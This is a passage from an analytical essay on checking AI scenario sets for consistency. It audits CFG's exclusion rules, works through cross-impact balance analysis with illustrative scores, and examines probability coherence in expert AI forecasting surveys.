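Analysts can't simply reuse the original results for the new set. Even if they used only the two extremes of each scale, the six 2026 variables would give 64 combinations and 60 pairings. Twenty of those pairings involve labour displacement, which was not a separate variable in 2023, so the original test can't have covered them.

### Auditing four published rules

CFG is more open about its method. It gives four exclusion rules and the reasoning behind them, so anyone can recalculate the result. The table shows which states each rule, as printed, forbids and how many of the 512 combinations it would remove on its own.

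| Forbidden states | Combinations removed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| No scalable alignment, no automated AI R&D | 128 | Alignment is less critical without this automation |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead over China, no safety agreement | 64 | All three cannot be true at once |
| Powerful open-weight models, inadequate guardrails | 128 | Scenarios with misuse are more relevant to policy |
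| Escalating US-China rivalry, no automated AI R&D | 128 | AI would probably not become a security priority |

Some combinations break more than one rule, so adding up the removals would count them more than once. The easiest way to count the survivors is to divide the variables into groups that no rule connects. Automated AI R&D, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations, of which five survive. The front-runner, the US lead and the safety agreement also have eight, of which seven survive, and open-weight models and guardrails have four, of which three survive. No rule involves economically useful agents, so that variable keeps both its states. Multiplying 5, 7, 3 and 2 gives 210 surviving combinations, or 41% of the total.

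CFG narrowed the combinations that passed the rules to about ten main narratives by grouping similar ones, choosing the groups it considered essential for policymakers, and absorbing variations that would not change a decision. CFG doesn't say whether the four printed rules were the only ones it used, so the count of 210 may be too high.

Only part of the reduction to 210 combinations comes from consistency. The front-runner rule is the only one that claims its states contradict each other, and applied alone it would leave 448 combinations. Adding the rivalry rule, a causal prediction that events can test, would leave 336. The rules on alignment and open-weight models remove another 126, and CFG justifies both rules by relevance.

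The alignment rule has a side effect that CFG probably didn't intend. It rules out futures that have neither automated AI R&D nor a known alignment method. The rivalry rule also removes escalating rivalry from futures without automated AI R&D. Of the 210 surviving futures, 42 have no automated AI R&D, and in all 42 alignment is solved and the US-China race hasn't escalated. An analyst who chose a slow future from this list would also be assuming both of these favorable conditions, though neither has anything to do with slow progress.

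CFG's reasoning suggests only that alignment matters less in these futures. A "not relevant" state, which Ritchey recommends for a different problem, would express this better. There would still be 210 combinations, but the 42 slower ones would no longer assume that developers had solved alignment.

The open-weight rule doesn't match its explanation, probably because of a misprint. CFG says it excluded futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. But the pairing it printed combines those models with inadequate guardrails, which make misuse most likely. Applied literally, the rule would remove the futures CFG wanted to keep, probably including its Decentralised Mayhem ending, which has a wave of hacking.

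Reversing the guardrails state also leaves 210 combinations, but 70 of them are different, so the total would not reveal the mistake. Even the corrected pairing would express the sentence poorly, because the guardrails variable covers protections in closed models and biological design tools, and none of the nine variables covers misuse of open-weight models.

### Contradictions that need three variables

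The front-runner rule is the only one of the four with three variables. CFG allows a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead to coexist, provided that a multilateral safety agreement exists. Its definition of a front-runner includes a multilateral consortium, which suggests how this could happen. A consortium could be two years ahead of everyone while the leading American and Chinese companies were level behind it.

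The other pairings in the rule are possible too. Without an agreement, an American company could be far ahead of all its rivals, so there would be a front-runner but no narrow lead. American and Chinese companies could also be in a close race without an agreement, and CFG uses such a race to illustrate how rivalry might escalate. A matrix of pairings would therefore rule out none of them, even if the three states could not all occur together.

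Replacing the rule with a ban on one of its pairings would remove too many combinations. Banning every front-runner that coincides with a narrow US lead would remove 128, twice as many as the original rule, including all those with a consortium as front-runner. Banning a narrow lead without an agreement would remove the close race that CFG wanted to explore.

The rule fails because it doesn't specify the front-runner's nationality. If a Chinese company were two years ahead and there were no agreement, all three states would hold under the definitions in CFG's table, but the rule would wrongly exclude this future.

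More detailed states would solve the problem. The front-runner variable could have five: none, American, Chinese, a multilateral consortium, and other. An American front-runner and a narrow US lead would then be an ordinary contradiction between two states, with or without an agreement. This would take more work, because the number of combinations would rise from 512 to 1,280 and pairings from 144 to 192.

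Other contradictions remain however carefully analysts define the states, because they arise from several obstacles combined. In the running example, a reviewer might reject the ban on pairing fast capability with contracting investment because companies could keep training larger models in data centres they had already built. The same reviewer might accept fast capability with binding limits because a growing supply of hardware would let researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms. Both explanations become much weaker if investment contracts while binding limits are in force, because the agreement prevents larger training runs and falling investment reduces the new hardware available for experiments.

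The reviewer could replace the investment ban with one that applies only when fast capability, contracting investment and binding limits occur together. If the open-weight ban stayed in place, 11 combinations would remain instead of nine.

Checking every set of three states takes much longer than checking pairs. CFG's nine variables have 672 such sets, compared with 144 pairs, and at two minutes each the sets would take more than 22 hours. Reading the 210 full combinations that survive the printed rules would take seven hours at the same rate and could also reveal conflicts among four or more states. This is a better use of time, although the assessors still have to decide how much each obstacle matters. Cross-impact balances handle this by scoring the strength of each influence and adding up the scores.

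## Testing all influences together: cross-impact balances

A combination can be under pressure to change even when every pairing in it is possible. The running example allows all six pairings among fast capability progress, booming investment, national and voluntary rules, and open-weight models that are far behind. But fast progress may give governments a reason to agree on limits, and weak open-weight models would make those limits easier to enforce, while the money at stake in an investment boom would make governments less willing to agree. Whether national rules can last depends on the strength of these three influences, which cross-consistency assessment doesn't record.

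Cross-impact balance analysis tests all the influences together. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed it in 2001, drawing on a family of techniques that dates from 1968. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the mathematics, most of which requires only addition and comparison. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the University of Stuttgart, maintains ScenarioWizard, software that does the calculation.

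### Scores and the summing rule

Analysts score the direct influence of every state on every state of the other variables. A positive score means the first state promotes the second, and a negative score means it hinders the second. Scores usually run from -3 to +3, although analysts can go outside this range for very strong influences.

Lloyd and Schweizer (2013), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, explain what each score represents. Knowing only that one variable is in a certain state, a judge decides whether its direct influence is evidence for or against another variable being in a particular state. These judgments can come from experts, published research or, more recently, language models.

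Cross-impact balances score influence in each direction, so a pairing that gets one mark in cross-consistency assessment gets two scores. The UK's six five-point scales have 375 pairings, which would need 750 scores.

Judges should score only direct influences, because the method works out the indirect ones. Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five acquaintances who each approve of a statement, reject it or have no opinion. Only two of the 243 combinations of opinions are consistent. Two of the acquaintances, Tom and Ray, agree in both, although neither directly influences the other.

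In Weimer-Jehle's notation, Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the score for the influence of state k of variable i on state l of variable j. A combination z contains one state, zᵢ, for each variable i. To find the total support for state l of variable j, the analyst adds up its scores from the states that the combination assigns to the other variables. The combination is consistent if, for every variable j and every state l of that variable:

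Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

The state chosen for each variable must have at least as much support as any other state of that variable.

The consistency margin shows how comfortably a variable passes. It is the total for the chosen state minus the highest total among the alternatives. The margin of a combination is the lowest margin among its variables. A combination with a margin of zero passes only by a tie, and one with a negative margin fails.

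Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores from one state to all the states of another variable add up to zero, because promoting one outcome means hindering its alternatives. This is optional, since adding the same number to all of those scores shifts every alternative equally and doesn't change the result.

Multiplying all the scores for influences on one variable by the same positive number doesn't change the result either. An expert who scores all the influences on governance can therefore give consistently stronger scores than colleagues working on other variables, and the outcome will be the same. The difference does matter if one expert scores all the effects of capability and another scores all the effects of investment, because their scores are added into the same totals.

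### Three of the 16 combinations pass

The scores in this table are invented to teach the method and are not estimates. Each score applies to the state at the top of its column, and the opposite state gets the same number with the sign reversed.

| Influence of | Fast capability | Booming investment | Binding limits | Open models close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast capability | – | +2 | +1 | -1 |
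| Slow capability | – | -2 | -1 | +1 |
| Booming investment | +3 | – | -1 | 0 |
| Contracting investment | -3 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Binding limits | -2 | -1 | – | -2 |
| National and voluntary rules | +1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Open models close | 0 | -1 | -2 | – |
| Open models far | 0 | 0 | +1 | – |

The scores for the effect of investment on capability and the effect of binding limits on open-weight models are based on the same arguments as the two pairwise bans. The other scores are based on the assumptions that progress attracts investment, that a boom gives companies and governments more to lose from a treaty, and that binding limits slow training and deter some investors. When open-weight models are close behind closed ones, they reduce the returns on closed models and make limits harder to enforce.

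One combination has fast capability, booming investment, binding limits and open-weight models far behind. Fast capability gets +3 from the boom and -2 from the limits, for a total of +1, so slow capability scores -1. Booming investment gets +2 from fast capability and -1 from the limits, for a total of +1. Binding limits get +1 from fast capability, -1 from the boom and +1 from open-weight models being far behind, also for a total of +1. If open-weight models were close behind, that state would get -1 and -2, so "far behind" scores +3. Every variable is in its higher-scoring state, so the combination passes, with a margin of 2 (the difference between +1 and -1).

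The next table gives the totals for the nine combinations that survive pairwise testing. A positive total favours fast capability, booming investment, binding limits or close open-weight models, and a negative total favours the opposite.

| Combination | Capability | Investment | Governance | Open models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, booming, binding, far | +1 | +1 | +1 | -3 | Passes |
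| Fast, booming, national, close | +4 | +1 | -2 | -1 | Fails on open models |
| Fast, booming, national, far | +4 | +2 | +1 | -1 | Fails on governance |
| Slow, booming, binding, far | +1 | -3 | -1 | -1 | Fails on all but open models |
| Slow, booming, national, close | +4 | -3 | -4 | +1 | Fails on capability and investment |
| Slow, booming, national, far | +4 | -2 | -1 | +1 | Fails on all but governance |
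| Slow, contracting, binding, far | -5 | -3 | 0 | -1 | Passes by a tie |
| Slow, contracting, national, close | -2 | -3 | -3 | +1 | Passes |
| Slow, contracting, national, far | -2 | -2 | 0 | +1 | Fails on open models |

The seven combinations that the pairwise bans removed also fail this test, so three of the 16 pass. In the one that passes by a tie, the pressures on governance cancel out. Slow progress makes a treaty less likely, weak open-weight models make it more likely, and the contraction has no effect on it.

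Capability and investment move together in all three. Neither pairwise ban rules out slow capability progress with booming investment, but the scores do, because a boom speeds up progress and slow progress drives investors away.

They also make the exclusion of fast capability with contracting investment depend less on one argument. A reviewer who expects companies to keep training in existing data centres might score the effect of a contraction on capability at -1 instead of -3. The same three combinations would still pass, mainly because fast progress would push investment back towards a boom.

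Binding limits hinder fast capability, but the two still appear together because the boom outweighs the limits. Letting one influence outweigh another is reasonable for causes, which vary in strength, but not for contradictions. An American front-runner can't coexist with a narrow American lead over China, however many other influences favour both. Analysts should exclude such contradictions with a separate rule, because other influences could outweigh a score of -3.

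A failed combination also needs an explanation in words. Lloyd and Schweizer note that combinations may fail because they are highly unlikely, physically impossible or logically inconsistent, and that the algorithm doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

### How one score decides whether there is a treaty

The combination of fast capability growth, booming investment, national rules and open-weight models far behind the frontier resembles the world of 2026, but it fails the consistency check. The version with open-weight models close behind the frontier also fails, though it better fits the UK government's estimate of the current gap.

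One explanation is that the present is a transitional state. Lloyd and Schweizer describe self-consistency as important for scenarios that are stable or follow long-term trends, so the criterion suits climate scenarios that run to 2100. An AI scenario for 2030 covers only a few years, so temporary conditions may still be in place when it ends.

The other explanation is that a score is wrong. In the original table, booming investment has a score of -1 for its effect on binding limits. The total for binding limits is +1 when capability is fast and open-weight models are far behind, so only the version with a treaty passes. If the score is -2, the total is zero, so the versions with and without a treaty tie and both pass. If the score is -3, the total is -1, and only the version without a treaty passes.

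An expert who believes a boom makes governments reluctant to limit AI could defend any of these three numbers. But a ministry that saw only the result for -1 would conclude that fast progress comes with a binding treaty, and one that saw only the result for -3 would conclude the opposite. Neither conclusion is safe, so the scenario set should include both versions and explain which judgement makes them differ.

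Raising and lowering each of the table's 16 nonzero scores by one point, one at a time, shows which results are more secure. Of the 32 resulting variants, 26 produce the same three combinations. The other six all change an influence on governance or open-weight models, and three of them allow the combination that resembles 2026. None of the 32 variants allows fast capability with contracting investment, or slow capability with booming investment.

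The link between capability and investment is therefore more secure than the result about treaties, but only because the table assumes strong influences in both directions. Changing one score at a time also misses errors that occur together. For example, an expert who exaggerates how much governments fear fast progress probably underestimates how much they want the gains from a boom.

### Following the pressures: succession

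When a combination fails, analysts can use a procedure called succession to see where the pressures lead. They move inconsistent variables to their favoured states, recalculate the totals, and repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose capability progress is fast, investment is booming, rules are national and open-weight models are close behind. Only the position of open-weight models is inconsistent, because fast progress makes it hard for them to keep up, so the analyst changes it to far behind. This raises the total for binding limits from -2 to +1, because a treaty is now easier to enforce. The analyst then changes governance from national rules to binding limits, which puts every variable in its favoured state and makes the combination consistent.

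Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for deciding what to move at each step:

- Under the global rule, every inconsistent variable moves at once.
- The incremental rule does the same but allows a variable to move only to a neighbouring state, such as from low to medium.
- Under the local rule, only the most inconsistent variable moves.
- Under the adiabatic rule, analysts rank the variables from fastest to slowest to react and move the first inconsistent one on the list.

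All four rules lead to the same set of consistent combinations, but they can produce different outcomes from the same starting point. One example starts with slow capability, booming investment, national rules and open-weight models far behind. Under the local rule, capability changes first because the boom pushes it so strongly, and the process ends with fast capability, booming investment, binding limits and open-weight models far behind. Under the adiabatic rule with investment at the top of the list, investors leave before progress speeds up. The process then ends with slow capability, contracting investment, national rules and open-weight models close behind, the opposite of the local rule's result on every variable. Under the global rule, the process never ends because capability, investment and open-weight models repeatedly all switch at once, then all switch back.

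Weimer-Jehle calls such a loop a cyclic attractor. Seven of the 16 starting combinations end in loops under the global rule, but none do under the local rule if equally inconsistent variables move together. Some loops may be realistic, like boom and bust, but the ones here come from assuming that every variable reacts at the same speed. Investors can change their plans within months, while a treaty can take years, so the adiabatic rule is a better starting point for AI.

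The weight of a consistent combination is the number of starting combinations that lead to it, including itself. In the running example, the three consistent combinations have weights of 4, 4 and 1 under the global rule, and 6, 6 and 4 under the local rule. Every starting combination counts equally toward a weight, however unlikely it is, so weights shouldn't be read as probabilities. For example, switching from the global to the local rule quadruples the weight of the combination that passes by a tie, but doesn't make that combination more probable.

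### What the method found in published emissions scenarios

One of the best-known uses of cross-impact balances to test scenarios that others had already published comes from climate research. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) commissioned and published in 2000, had four main storylines. Lloyd and Schweizer explain that its authors began with two uncertainties: whether the world would become more global or more regional, and whether development would be conventional or sustainable. Combining these gave four worlds, and the authors then agreed on what population, growth, energy use and fossil fuels would look like in each.

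For example, one world combined regionalism with conventional development. The group gave it slower economic growth, rapid population growth and continued reliance on cheap fossil fuels. Each link is plausible, but the group had to keep all of them in mind at once, and readers can't reconstruct how it weighed them.

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) tested these storylines with cross-impact balances. They found that the four varied widely in internal consistency and that the IPCC's set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

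The second result matters more for people who use scenarios, because they would be unprepared for the missing future. Checking the four IPCC storylines more carefully could not have revealed it, because it was a combination the IPCC had not written up. Published AI scenario sets could have similar gaps, since they also describe only a few futures in detail.

The finding depends on Schweizer and Kriegler's judgements about how the variables affect each other, and it doesn't show that carbon-intensive development was likely. Other experts might have scored these effects differently, but they could change a score and run the test again, which they could not do with the original group's discussion.

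A small example in Lloyd and Schweizer shows how a storyline can fail. High education, high income and low population support each other. If education is low but the other two stay the same, the combination is inconsistent, because low education wouldn't be expected to lead to high income or low population. A writer who began with rich countries and slow population growth could easily miss this inconsistency when adding details about education.

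Lloyd and Schweizer argue that the method is more objective than group storytelling. They cite a review of 136 studies in which formal procedures almost always predicted at least as well as human judgement. The studies covered questions such as whether someone would break parole, where researchers could check the answer. Nobody has comparable results for scenarios of the distant future, so the review supports using formal procedures in general but doesn't show that scores for climate or AI are accurate.

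### No AI study found, but a close relative

A limited search in October 2026 found no cross-impact balance study of AI futures, although one may exist. The closest match was a model of global crises from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2.5, and *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) describes its successor.

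The model has 11 variables, including type of government, world order, economy, energy and information technology. Together they have 45 states, which give 4,050,000 combinations for the world in 2040. The institute's team filled in 1,832 scores, using data, scientific studies and expert knowledge. In each version, only 11 combinations, or about one in 368,000, are fully consistent.

Homer-Dixon highlights three of the 11. "Illiberal blocs" has illiberal democracies, rival blocs, low growth and an unmanaged rollout of information technology. "Mad Max" combines collapsed states and economies with a limited rollout. The "Hope Attractor" has strong democracies, a rules-based world order, guided growth and a managed rollout.

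These results can't be used as exclusion rules for AI because the technology variable covers how information technology spreads and whether anyone manages it, but not how capable it is. The design could be adapted for AI with a manageable amount of work. Adding a capability variable with three states would triple the number of combinations to 12,150,000 and require 270 new scores.

In ScenarioWizard's output for version 2.5, the three combinations with the largest weights have a consistency value of zero, so each passes the consistency test only by a tie. Together they attract about 62% of all combinations. Changing one score by a single point could make any of them inconsistent, so anyone adapting the matrix should check these ties first.

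The ties also inflate the number of consistent futures. Two of the three combinations are identical except for global warming by 2100, which is between 2.5 and 4°C in one and more than 4°C in the other. A variable's own state doesn't count towards its total, so both levels of warming must have the same support. Another pair in the output differs in the same way. Counting warming above 2.5°C as one outcome leaves the model with at most nine distinct futures.

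The test measures whether a combination is self-reinforcing, not how likely the world is to reach it. It therefore doesn't establish Homer-Dixon and colleagues' claim that the consistent combinations are the world's most probable futures. They also expect errors in the scores to be mostly unbiased and to cancel out, which would be more convincing if many people had scored the matrix independently. Members of a single team may share a mistaken view of how governments behave, and their errors would then add up.

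Another problem is that a score of 3 in this model indicates high confidence that an influence exists, whereas in Weimer-Jehle's account higher scores indicate stronger influences. Experts might be very sure that booming investment has a small effect on governance, but unsure whether a major AI accident would have a huge effect. Scores based on confidence would then give more weight to the small effect.

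The scoring used by Homer-Dixon's team also hides uncertainty, because a 0 can mean no identifiable influence, high uncertainty or influences that offset each other. The model treats all three as no influence. Many influences in an AI matrix would be highly uncertain, so marking them as unknown and testing several values would be safer than setting them all to zero.

The weight of the Hope Attractor grew from about 10,000 in version 2.5 to 51,733 in version 3.0. Part of this growth may come from a new succession rule. Version 2.5 used the global rule, while version 3.0 moves only the most inconsistent variable and allows only jumps that the team considers possible. But the energy state in "Mad Max" also changed between versions, which a new succession rule can't explain, so the team must have changed some scores or definitions too. The growth is therefore not evidence that a better future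 has become easier to reach.

### Scenarios with several time periods

In the basic method, a succession step could last a month or a decade, and the scores stay the same from step to step. This is a serious limitation for AI scenarios, in which influences may change quickly. For example, a boom might make governments reluctant to accept limits in 2027 but matter less in 2030 if a major accident happens in between.

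*An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) describes several attempts to account for time in the method. In dynamic cross-impact balance analysis, which Vögele and colleagues introduced in 2019, analysts build a matrix for the first period and find its consistent combinations. If a variable has reached a chosen threshold in one of these combinations, they build a new matrix for the next period. The results form a tree in which each path is a possible history. Broska and colleagues used this method in 2022 to study the future of community energy projects in Germany.

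The drawback is that experts can't score the second period until the first is solved, because they don't know which thresholds will be reached. Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023) instead combined the method with Markov chains, which give the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Their version shows possible routes to a consistent combination but, according to Zhao, doesn't extend the analysis into later periods.

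Zhao proposes a simpler procedure. Experts score a separate matrix for each period, all at once, using the same variables and states throughout. The analyst then finds the consistent combination with the largest weight in each period and links these combinations into a chain, which Zhao presents as the most probable path.

This saves work, but each matrix is solved separately, so the combination chosen for 2030 doesn't depend on the one chosen for 2028. Zhao recognises that a chain could jump from an extremely good future to an extremely bad one if the two have equal weights. The running example has this problem because its two heaviest combinations have equal weights under both the global and local rules but differ in every variable.

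Zhao suggests breaking such ties by giving better states higher values when studying development, or worse states higher values when studying decline. This can help an analyst find a route to a particular goal. But the resulting chain reflects what the analyst was looking for, so it should not be called the most probable path.

Another option is to begin each period where the last one ended. Suppose the running example had one period from 2026 to 2028 and another from 2029 to 2030. In the first, governments are competing for the gains from AI, and the effect of booming investment on binding limits is -3. In the second, that effect weakens to -1, and all the other scores stay the same.

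If the first period starts with fast capability, booming investment, national rules and close open-weight models, succession moves open-weight models from close to far behind, then stops. National rules are now consistent because the boom outweighs the pressure for a treaty. In the second period, the boom's weaker score makes the same combination inconsistent, and succession moves governance to binding limits. The treaty appears because the influences have changed, so the analyst has to explain why the boom matters less after 2028.

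The states would need new definitions for this to work, since every threshold in the running example refers to 2030. The analyst would also have to check whether governments could negotiate the treaty and bring it into force within 2029, since its definition requires it to apply throughout 2030.

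## Testing the probabilities attached to scenarios

Readers often assign their own probabilities to scenarios that come with none. A ministry that divides a budget between possible futures does so at least implicitly. These probabilities can contradict each other, or the scenario set's exclusion rules, even when each scenario is coherent.

### How much two states must overlap

Suppose a panel gives fast capability a probability of 0.7 and binding international limits a probability of 0.4. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 100 equally likely futures, 70 have fast capability and 40 have binding limits. At most 40 futures can have both. At least 10 must have both, because only 30 futures have slow capability and the other 10 with limits have to go somewhere. The probability of the pairing is therefore between 0.1 and 0.4. For any two states A and B:

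max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

A panel that gives these probabilities can't also call the pairing impossible, because the probabilities of two states that can't occur together must add up to no more than 1. In the running example, ruling out fast capability with contracting investment limits the probability of contracting investment to 0.3. Ruling out binding limits with open-weight models close behind limits the probability of close open-weight models to 0.6. An expert who knows that open-weight models are currently about three months behind might want a figure above 0.6, and would then have to lower the probability of binding limits or drop the rule.

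Checking two states at a time can miss a conflict among three. Suppose a panel banned every pairing among fast capability, contracting investment and binding limits, and gave each state a probability of 0.4. Each pair would add up to an acceptable 0.8. But no future could contain more than one of the three states, so the probability of getting one of them would be 1.2, which is impossible. The complete test is to look for non-negative probabilities for the 16 combinations that add up to 1 and reproduce every number the panel gave. A spreadsheet solver can do this.

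### Repairing conditional probabilities

Suppose the panel also puts the chance of binding limits at 0.2 if capability is fast and 0.3 if it is slow. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.23, not 0.4. The first test would not detect this inconsistency, because the implied probability of fast capability with limits, 0.14, is within the bounds. Changing the 0.7 cannot raise the overall chance to 0.4, because any weighted average of 0.2 and 0.3 lies between them.

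| Repair | Limits if fast | Limits if slow | Limits overall | Fast capability with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the overall figure | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Raise the figure for fast capability | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Raise the figure for slow capability | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Raise both in proportion | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

All four repairs are coherent, but they imply different forecasts. The second reverses the panel's view that fast progress makes limits less likely, and the third makes a treaty almost certain if progress is slow. The people who gave the numbers should choose the repair, because only they know what each number is based on. An analyst who chooses without telling them is substituting a different forecast for theirs. If the 0.4 was a general impression of how diplomacy is going, it is probably the number to change. If treaty lawyers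 gave the 0.4 and AI researchers gave the conditional figures, the two groups need to discuss their estimates with each other.

The calculation works only if the states cover every possibility. The running example has only booming and contracting investment, which leaves out a modest rise in spending. A forecast of limits that depends on investment therefore needs a third conditional probability for that case.

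A conditional probability also doesn't show what causes what. The panel might think limits are less likely when capability advances quickly because fast progress makes governments reluctant to agree to them, or because limits slow progress. Cross-impact balances score those two influences separately, so the conditional probabilities aren't enough to work out the scores.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

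*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, seems to contain a contradiction of this kind. One question defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another defined full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included instructions to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

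The forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks, based on 1,714 answers, and in 2116 for occupations, based on 774. To get these dates, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found where the average crossed 50%. Neither date is the answer of a middle respondent, though people often call them medians. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

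The argument for incoherence is that if an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Full automation should then be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the forecast puts it 69 years later.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says only some participants got the question about tasks, so perhaps few individuals contradicted themselves. But the averages are still inconsistent, because randomly chosen groups of this size should hold similar views, and if everyone's two curves were in the right order, the average curves would be too.

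The case for treating the questions about tasks and full automation as different is based on the wording and questions around their definitions. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents gave automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add that people may have included physical work only when thinking about occupations, or thought about adoption despite being told not to.

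Wording can move these dates a long way. For the question about tasks, asking for the year when the chance reaches 50% put that year 17 years away, while asking for the chance by given years put it 34 years away. But the difference between the two definitions was much bigger, with horizons of 24 and 93 years.

As written, the two forecasts are incoherent, and the most likely reason is that many respondents answered a different question from the one written. The incoherence doesn't show which date is wrong. Thinking about the last occupation to be automated may have distorted people's answers, or it may have reminded them of hard tasks they would otherwise have forgotten.

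The survey doesn't support using 2047 as the date for capability and 2116 as the date for employment, because neither question was about adoption. A scenario writer who made this easy mistake would conclude that experts expect people to keep their jobs for decades after machines can do everything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes a related mistake when it describes the later date as requiring economic deployment.

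The gap has appeared in every edition. The figures for the latest one come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Year of survey | 50% for every task | 50% for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published its December 2024 survey in September 2026, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis. Portfolio.hu writes that the researchers still can't fully explain the gap, and that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

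### Asking for the economy that goes with each trajectory

Conditional forecasting pairs capability trajectories with economic conditions directly, because researchers describe a trajectory and ask what growth or employment would be if it came true. The most detailed example is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 forecasters with records of high accuracy ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

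Respondents saw three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all five-day jobs. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not companies were using it.

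The table gives the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts for the United States. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports the growth figures for slow and moderate progress, and InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports the participation figures for all three scenarios. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and was 62.6% in 2025.

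| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| Annual GDP growth, late 2040s | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | about 58% |

Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.6%, close to the economists' overall forecast of 2.5%. The same calculation for participation gives 57.6%. This is only a rough test, because the weighted forecasts must equal the overall forecast for averages but not for medians. The near-match is also partly the result of earlier checks. Karger and colleagues asked participants whose conditional and overall forecasts conflicted to reconsider them. They removed some of the forecasts that participants left unchanged, and say the process made little difference to the results.

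Participation falls by more than three points even with slow progress. In the rapid scenario it drops to 55%, and the economists attribute only about half of that drop to AI.

The ranges are more useful than the medians for judging exclusion rules. Under rapid progress, the economists' typical range for growth in the late 2040s is 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of growth below that range and a 10% chance of growth above it. Multiplying the 10% chance of growth under 1% by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives the combination a probability of roughly 1.4%. A writer may leave out such a future as improbable, but can't cite these economists to call it impossible. Growth models could justify figures well above 7%, and the AI professionals' median of 5.3% was higher than the economists' median.

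These forecasts are a limited source of pairings. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so the figures for 2050 don't apply to a trajectory that stays slow for another 20 years. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the team contacted completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The team reweighted the economists by experience and region, but that can't correct for any difference in outlook between people who accept such an invitation and people who don't.

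The policy results are more informative about a policy's likely effects than about when governments would adopt it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, economists expected retraining for displaced workers to raise labor force participation by one percentage point under rapid progress, and a universal basic income to lower it by two. About 72% supported retraining, but they gave it only a 10% chance of happening. A writer pairing a capability trajectory with a policy would need separate estimates of that chance for slow, moderate and rapid progress.

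Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from the same AI capabilities, not because they expected different speeds of progress. If so, a set of scenarios that varies only the speed, like the appliedAI Institute's, leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US adults and Anthropic staff, points the other way. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. But this compares different people, who may also differ in other ways, such as how pessimistic they are. Karger and colleagues asked each person about several capability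 levels, which better shows what that person thinks capability would do to the economy.

Whether a number can be used in these calculations also depends on the exact question asked. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post, noted that the experts had been asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress may think it has almost no chance of being the most popular answer. The institute corrected its wording in *Introducing LEAP*, but anyone who had used the 23% to weight conditional forecasts would have to redo their calculations.

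### Automated checks of forecasters

A scenario team can check a few dozen probabilities by hand. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated such checks for language models that make forecasts. Their software starts with ordinary forecasting questions, builds logically related ones, asks the model each one separately and measures how badly the answers conflict. Its ten checks include the bounds on a joint probability, the rule that an event's probability must equal the weighted average of its conditional probabilities, and the rule that an event can't be more likely than one it implies.

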